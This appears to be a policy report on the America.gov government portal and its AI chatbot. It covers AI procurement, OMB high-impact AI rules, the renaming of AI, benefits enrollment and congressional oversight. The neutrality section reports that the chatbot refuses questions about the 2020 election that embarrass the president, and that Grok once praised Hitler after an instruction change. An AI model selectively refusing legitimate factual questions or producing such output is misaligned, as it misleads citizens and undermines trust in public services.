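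Trump made a similar commitment in December 2020, when he signed an order on trustworthy AI directing agencies to use AI that was "accurate, reliable, and effective" and to be transparent about it. That order led to public inventories of how agencies use AI, but not to a common standard for accuracy. Section 2(e) may well not produce one either unless OMB specifies in its implementation memo who must measure the chatbot's accuracy and what happens if it is poor.

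### Executive Order 14434 and the name "super intelligence"

The unusual term in section 2(e) comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day. That order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Both orders appeared in the same issue of the Federal Register.

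For now, the order gives "superintelligence" the meaning that Congress gave "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. This is much broader than the term's usual meaning in AI research, where it refers to a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. An email spam filter fits the order's definition, so readers can't infer from the term how capable the America.gov chatbot is.

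The new name applies to agencies' letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The firm warned that federal terms could come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already announced that it was updating its communications.

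According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social media site, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. He also posted a page of the document with the signatures of six technology leaders, including Musk and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose companies supply the models for America.gov.

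The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A proposal has no legal effect until Congress passes it, so the deadline by itself changed nothing for America.gov. If Congress later narrowed the definition of AI to very advanced systems, section 2(e) might no longer cover an ordinary chatbot.

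### Whether America.gov is "high-impact" AI

Two older OMB memorandums govern agencies' use of AI, M-25-21 on using it and M-25-22 on buying it. Both were issued on 3 April 2025. They still use the term "AI", and the change of name does not alter them. GSA, which operates America.gov, has to follow them.

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to decide requests for critical benefits. A use can still be high-impact even if a human official gives final approval.

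At launch, the chatbot probably fell outside the definition. If Ruth asks how to replace her Social Security card, no official bases a decision on the answer. A wrong answer may persuade someone not to claim a benefit, which can harm them as much as a refusal, but including the chatbot for that reason stretches the definition, because the person made the decision and can still apply. The case for including it gets stronger as the site handles more of the process.

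| What the AI does | Is it probably high-impact? |
|---|---|
| Explains how to apply for a benefit | No, because no agency bases a decision on the answer |
| Copies details from an uploaded document into a form | Probably not, if the applicant checks the form before submitting it |
| Tells applicants that they don't qualify and ends the application | Probably yes, because it controls access to the benefit |
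| Recommends that the agency approve or reject a claim | Yes, if the recommendation is a principal basis for the decision |

The third case could arise soon after America.gov starts taking applications, possibly without anyone planning it. Designers often start a form with a few screening questions to save people time. If AI interprets the answers and turns an applicant away, the agency never receives an application, so the applicant has no decision to appeal.

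For high-impact uses, an agency must test the AI before using it, write an assessment of its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it and give people a way to challenge the outcome. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this for existing systems, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each agency decides whether its own uses are high-impact. This is a weakness, because GSA would be classifying a project that the president personally launched.

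M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. GSA's entry for America.gov should show how it has classified the site.

Under M-25-22, which deals with contracts, agencies must forbid suppliers from using nonpublic agency data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also avoid depending on one supplier, and using both Gemini and Grok may help with this. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025, so its effect on America.gov depends on which contracts GSA is using.

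### The order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order lets agencies buy a large language model only if it follows two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, OMB told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

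By this standard, the chatbot's first answer about 2020 was the right one. It accurately stated a historical fact, and the president's disagreement alone doesn't make it partisan. The later refusals are harder to judge. A refusal isn't false, and a chatbot that declines all questions about elections treats both parties alike. But a chatbot that answers some disputed questions and avoids those that embarrass the president is not neutral in the ordinary sense.

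Even so, the refusals probably don't breach the order, which regulates the models that agencies buy and the companies that develop them. If government staff added the filter to America.gov, Google and xAI would still have kept to the principles. The order penalizes only suppliers, which can lose a contract and have to pay for removing their model, and not the government for changes it makes itself.

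Grok's record shows why an agency might want its own controls. In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the neutrality order, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the instructions it gave the model. A supplier can make such a change without retraining the model, so GSA needs to keep testing models after approving them.

### How the government obtained the models

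FedScoop reported that it wasn't clear at the launch how the government had procured Gemini and Grok. GSA runs both of the obvious possibilities, but no published account connects either to America.gov.

OneGov is a program that GSA started in April 2025 to negotiate prices for the whole government. AI companies offered it steep discounts. In August 2025 Google agreed to supply Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency through 2026, and the next month xAI offered Grok at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. Google and xAI, the two companies behind America.gov, therefore already had deals with GSA, which operates the site.

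That is suggestive, but the deals were mainly for tools that federal employees use at work. A public website needs a different kind of access, in which its software sends each question to the supplier and the site's operator usually pays by the amount of text. If a million people a day each asked one question, and each answer cost a cent, the bill would be $3.65 million a year. That is modest for a federal website but far more than 89 cents. GSA may have negotiated a separate price or bought the access through a cloud computing company.

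If America.gov relies on the promotional deals, GSA will have to negotiate new prices when they expire, for a service that the president has told agencies to depend on. Google's offer ends just before the site is due to begin taking applications, and xAI's ends in March 2027.

The other possibility is USAi, a platform that GSA opened in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several companies in one place. It was free at first, but GSA has since started charging agencies. Like America.gov, USAi connects one website to several companies' models. However, it was built for government staff, and GSA could equally have connected America.gov to the suppliers directly.

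Besides the price, the contracts should show what Google and xAI may do with a letter that someone uploads, whether they must warn GSA before changing a model, and who is responsible for a harmful answer. Trump says Musk inspired the project, and Musk's company, xAI, supplies one of its models. That is a reason to find out how GSA chose the suppliers, though it isn't evidence that the choice was improper.

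### The AI Action Plan and the June 2026 order

America.gov fits the administration's policy of using more AI in government. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). They published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the same day as the neutrality order.

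Most of the plan concerns industry, energy and competition with China, but one part covers the government's own use of AI. That part recommended that GSA create a set of AI tools for agencies, and GSA presented USAi as a way to carry out the plan. It also recommended that OMB bring together agencies with high-impact services to try using AI to serve the public better. America.gov closely matches that aim, but the plan did not propose a single portal or a public chatbot. Trump has said work on the site began almost on the first day of his administration, which would be months before the plan existed.

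The June 2026 order on advanced AI has even less to do with the site. It set up a voluntary framework for companies developing the most capable models, as Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to create a secret test to identify these "frontier" models. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify.

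This framework is meant for companies like Google and SpaceXAI, so future versions of Gemini or Grok may be tested before they reach America.gov. But the test would measure how powerful a model is, so a model could easily qualify as a frontier system and still give Ruth the wrong answer about her passport.

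## Responses and implementation, October to December 2026

OMB did not appear to have issued its implementation memo by early December, but the memo wasn't due until 28 December. No draft had surfaced either, though that is only weak evidence of delay. FedScoop's *Draft OMB memo mandates agency use of Login-dot-gov on government websites* (2026) described the draft of M-26-18, the Login.gov memo, only five days before Vought signed the final version. Most of the public discussion in the meantime was about whether a portal was the right place to start.

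### What agencies did in October and November

In the last week of October, the Treasury moved away from the shared sign-in that the order depends on. It began requiring people to use the commercial service ID.me to reach TreasuryDirect, the only electronic platform where they can buy and redeem US savings bonds. On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Treasury to delay the change until at least after the 2027 tax filing deadline, FedScoop reported. They argued that older Americans hold most of these bonds and may struggle with the switch. They also asked why the IRS still used ID.me after announcing in 2022 that it would move away from it. (In January 2026 the IRS awarded the company a contract worth more than $1 billion without competition.)

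A Treasury official responded that ID.me protects users from identity theft, and the company said it had outperformed the alternatives on customer service and fraud. The Treasury probably hasn't broken any rules, since the M-26-18 deadlines for existing websites have not yet passed. But TreasuryDirect is very likely a covered service under the America.gov order, because buying a bond isn't filing a tax return and far more than 100,000 people use the platform. Savers who open an ID.me account this winter may therefore need a Login.gov account within two years to reach the same bonds through America.gov. The choice of ID.me is harder to understand because the Treasury's chief information officer is also acting head of Login.gov.

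In the second week of November, the Department of Veterans Affairs redesigned its homepage. Will (2026) reported in *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming* that AI-friendly changes would follow. Clearer pages could improve the answers from America.gov's chatbot, which draws on them, but they don't let veterans file claims on America.gov.

Neither GSA nor the White House appears to have published usage figures for America.gov. Total visits in the first weeks would be hard to interpret, because many people came to see what the chatbot would say about Trump. Fewer calls to agencies about things the chatbot can explain would be better evidence that it helps.

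### The argument that a portal is not enough

Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, studies what he calls administrative burdens. These include learning costs (finding out what help exists and whether one qualifies) and compliance costs (filling in forms and proving one's identity and eligibility). In *America.gov*, a review published a week after the site's launch, Moynihan (2026) concluded that the site reduces learning costs but not compliance costs.

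He is a severe critic of the administration, but his review was partly favorable. He found the answers basically reliable and liked that the chatbot could tailor them to a user's circumstances, though he suspected that any commercial chatbot would do about as well if the user told it to rely on credible government sources. His main complaint was that the site had launched without a connection to Login.gov, which he considered a minimum for what the White House was promising. He also worried that if half the country came to see the site as partisan, they would be less willing to use it and a future government would drop it.

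Mikey Dickerson, formerly of the U.S. Digital Service, was blunter, telling the Wall Street Journal that a single portal is "the first idea that everybody has" and that earlier attempts had ended up half broken (quoted in Moynihan). Some conservatives also wanted to see more, judging by the title of Rogers's (2026) column for the right-wing site Townhall, *America.gov Built a Front Door. Show Us the House*.

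On 30 October, a group of former government technology leaders proposed an alternative. They want to go beyond a single portal and change the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enroll people in federal and state benefit programs, Robles reported. An eligibility system applies a program's rules to an applicant's income, household and other details. If the applicant qualifies, an enrollment system opens the case and starts the benefit. If either system is slow, delivering applications to it faster mostly moves the wait to a later stage.

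Much of this is outside the order's reach. State and local governments run most safety-net programs, according to *Investments in benefits eligibility*, a page from 10x, a GSA program that funds small technology projects. The former officials' proposal therefore needs the states' cooperation, which a federal website doesn't.

### An application for food assistance and Medicaid

Ruth's dealings with government become more complicated if she loses her job. She and her husband share a house with her brother, and the three of them buy food and cook together. If she asks America.gov for help with groceries, a good answer would tell her about SNAP, mention that she may also qualify for Medicaid, and link to her state's application. That could save her several evenings of searching.

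An applicant may need only one form if her state has combined its benefits applications. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* cites a 2025 count by the nonprofit Code for America that found 35 states offered a combined application for at least three programs. America.gov has less to add in those states because they have already merged the forms.

After Ruth submits the form, her wait depends on the state. She needs a SNAP interview, usually by phone, and proof of her household's income. The state generally has 30 days to decide on SNAP, or seven if the household has almost no money, and 45 days for Medicaid. A shortage of caseworkers delays her whether she started at America.gov or at the county office.

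| Stage | What a better entry point could save | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the programs | Most of the searching | Little |
| Filling in the form | Retyping details, if the state accepts them from America.gov | Questions that only one program asks |
| Proving identity | A second check, if the state accepts Login.gov | The state's own checks otherwise |
| Proving income | A list of the right documents | Getting the documents, and the state's review of them |
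| SNAP interview | Nothing | The wait for an appointment |
| Decision | Time lost to an incomplete form | The state's backlog |
| Renewal | A missed deadline, if the site sends reminders | Proving income again |

If Ruth spends three days finding and completing the form and the state then takes 27 days to decide, a portal that halves her time gets her the benefit a day and a half sooner. A state system that confirmed her income without asking for documents might save a week or more. Many states already approve some Medicaid applications within a day by checking income against other records. But state wage records are often months old and would still show Ruth as employed.

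GSA researchers were studying this problem before the America.gov project became public. Its Public Benefits Studio (2026) interviewed 20 agency officials, policy experts and technical specialists between November 2024 and January 2025. The team concluded that more automated verification by the federal government could speed enrollment, reduce fraud and save "years and millions in costs", though 20 interviews can't establish how large the savings would be.

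Medicaid will also soon require more proof. Under a law Trump signed in July 2025, states that expanded the program must require many adults to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering from January 2027, unless the state gets extra time or the person is exempt. These states must also review those adults' eligibility every six months. America.gov is due to begin taking applications at about the same time, and could explain these rules to Ruth but not waive them.

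### Which changes need Congress

The two programs define Ruth's household differently. SNAP generally counts people who live together and share food, so her brother's wages count against her. Medicaid generally uses the tax return she files with her husband, which leaves her brother out. A combined form therefore needs questions about both food sharing and tax filing, and the state has to calculate her income twice.

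In July 2026, former government technology leaders asked Congress to align such definitions across federal programs (Robles, 2026, *Government service delivery needs standard definitions, former government tech leaders say*). Aligning them would change who gets help. Ruth might lose Medicaid if both programs counted the brother, and SNAP would cost more if neither did. Congress wrote the basis of both definitions into law, so OMB can't align them by memo.

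Other changes need no new law. *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, argues that a future administration could automate benefits and cut paperwork under existing authority. States can also act on their own. *Four ways agencies can enhance their public benefit infrastructure* (Levinson, November 2026) reported on recommendations that included making better use of the data states have. On this view, the administration could have started with eligibility checks in 2025 and added the portal later.

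### The case for starting with the entry point

Joe Gebbia argues for the portal on the grounds that people shouldn't have to know how the government is organized. "You search, and you never go back into the maze," he told the Wall Street Journal. Ough (2026) welcomed the site for similar reasons in *America.gov is taking on dysfunctional bureaucracy*, complaining that American online services had stayed clunky while other Western countries modernized theirs.

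The National Design Studio also claims on its website that Americans lose more than ten billion hours a year "waiting, searching, repeating, timing out, starting over". The number comes from an OMB report on federal paperwork between 2018 and 2021. That report adds up agencies' estimates of the time people and businesses spend on federal forms and record-keeping, not time lost on websites. More than half of those hours go on taxes, and the order exempts tax filing. The figure therefore greatly overstates how much time America.gov could save.

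The administration has better arguments than that number. A search page can help people now because it doesn't require an act of Congress or an agreement with fifty states, while reforming the eligibility systems would take years. It can matter most to people who would otherwise never apply. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) links separate applications to lower enrollment, partly because people on one program don't realize they qualify for another. If Ruth would not otherwise have heard of Medicaid, the portal has helped her far more than the day and a half it saved would suggest.

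A popular portal could also help with the harder work. If thousands of people abandon the same form at the same question, GSA will know what to ask the agency to fix, and the agency will find it harder to deny the problem. This will work only if GSA collects that information without tracking individuals and the agency has someone who can make the change.

Since 2007, as Moynihan notes, Denmark has had a central platform where people can find and use government services. But by then it had been assigning residents a single personal number and recording them in a national register for almost forty years. Denmark built the platform on shared records, which the United States doesn't have and many Americans would oppose.

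### Whether agencies have the staff

Moynihan (2026) estimated in *The Department of Now*, published on 1 December, that DOGE had removed 20,000 technologists from the government, but he gave no source for the number. He also wrote that the Office of Personnel Management had halved the hiring goal of Tech Force, its program for recruiting engineers, from 1,000 to 500. Even if only 10,000 technologists left, Tech Force would replace one in twenty of them. By his account, one in six of all federal employees left in a single year.

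In October, Government Executive reported that workforce cuts were linked to lower satisfaction with government services, and that only the State Department and GSA had improved their scores over the previous year. The State Department is behind the passport plan, and GSA runs America.gov. Most of the responses must have come before the site launched, so they can't be used to measure its effect, but they suggest that these two agencies are in better shape than most.

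Contractors and AI coding tools can do much of the programming needed to connect a service. The agency still needs people who know why an old benefits system rejects certain applications and who can check that the new connection follows the law. The Studio can't supply that knowledge from the White House. Moynihan calls the Studio's work so far superficial, which is a fair description of most of its sites, though harsh on the retirement site.

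### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They can change oversight first, because investigations don't need Trump's signature. Wyden and Warren, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and Banking committees, are in line to chair them. As chairs, they could use hearings and subpoenas to pursue their questions about ID.me.

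Congress will find it easier to question GSA about America.gov than to question the people who designed the site. GSA's leaders routinely testify to Congress, whereas presidents of both parties have often refused to let White House staff do so. This supports Moynihan's argument that a unit accountable to Congress should run major technology projects.

Committee chairs can also ask GAO to audit the site. These reviews often take about a year, so one requested in January might not appear before 2028. GSA's inspector general, whose office exposed the false claims about Login.gov in 2023, can start an investigation without a request.

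Congress could give agencies money to connect their services, starting with the spending bills for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. It could also attach conditions, such as requiring GSA to report usage and accuracy before spending the full amount. Trump would have to sign those bills, but he needs them to keep the government open, so Democrats have more leverage with them than with a separate bill about America.gov.

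Larger reforms face a veto and usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Amira Boland and Tara McGuinness have proposed a Department of Services. Their reasoning, set out in Just Security's *Reinvention Blueprint No. 1*, is that three decades of new teams and initiatives made some progress without making service delivery the government's central concern. Moynihan wants something similar, with more power than 18F and the U.S. Digital Service had, because former staff told him they lacked the authority to modernize services. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Government Better* (2026) offers the election's winners more modest ideas for answering phones faster and clearing backlogs. Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that moves his design team's work to a department answerable to Congress, so a new department would probably have to wait for the next president.
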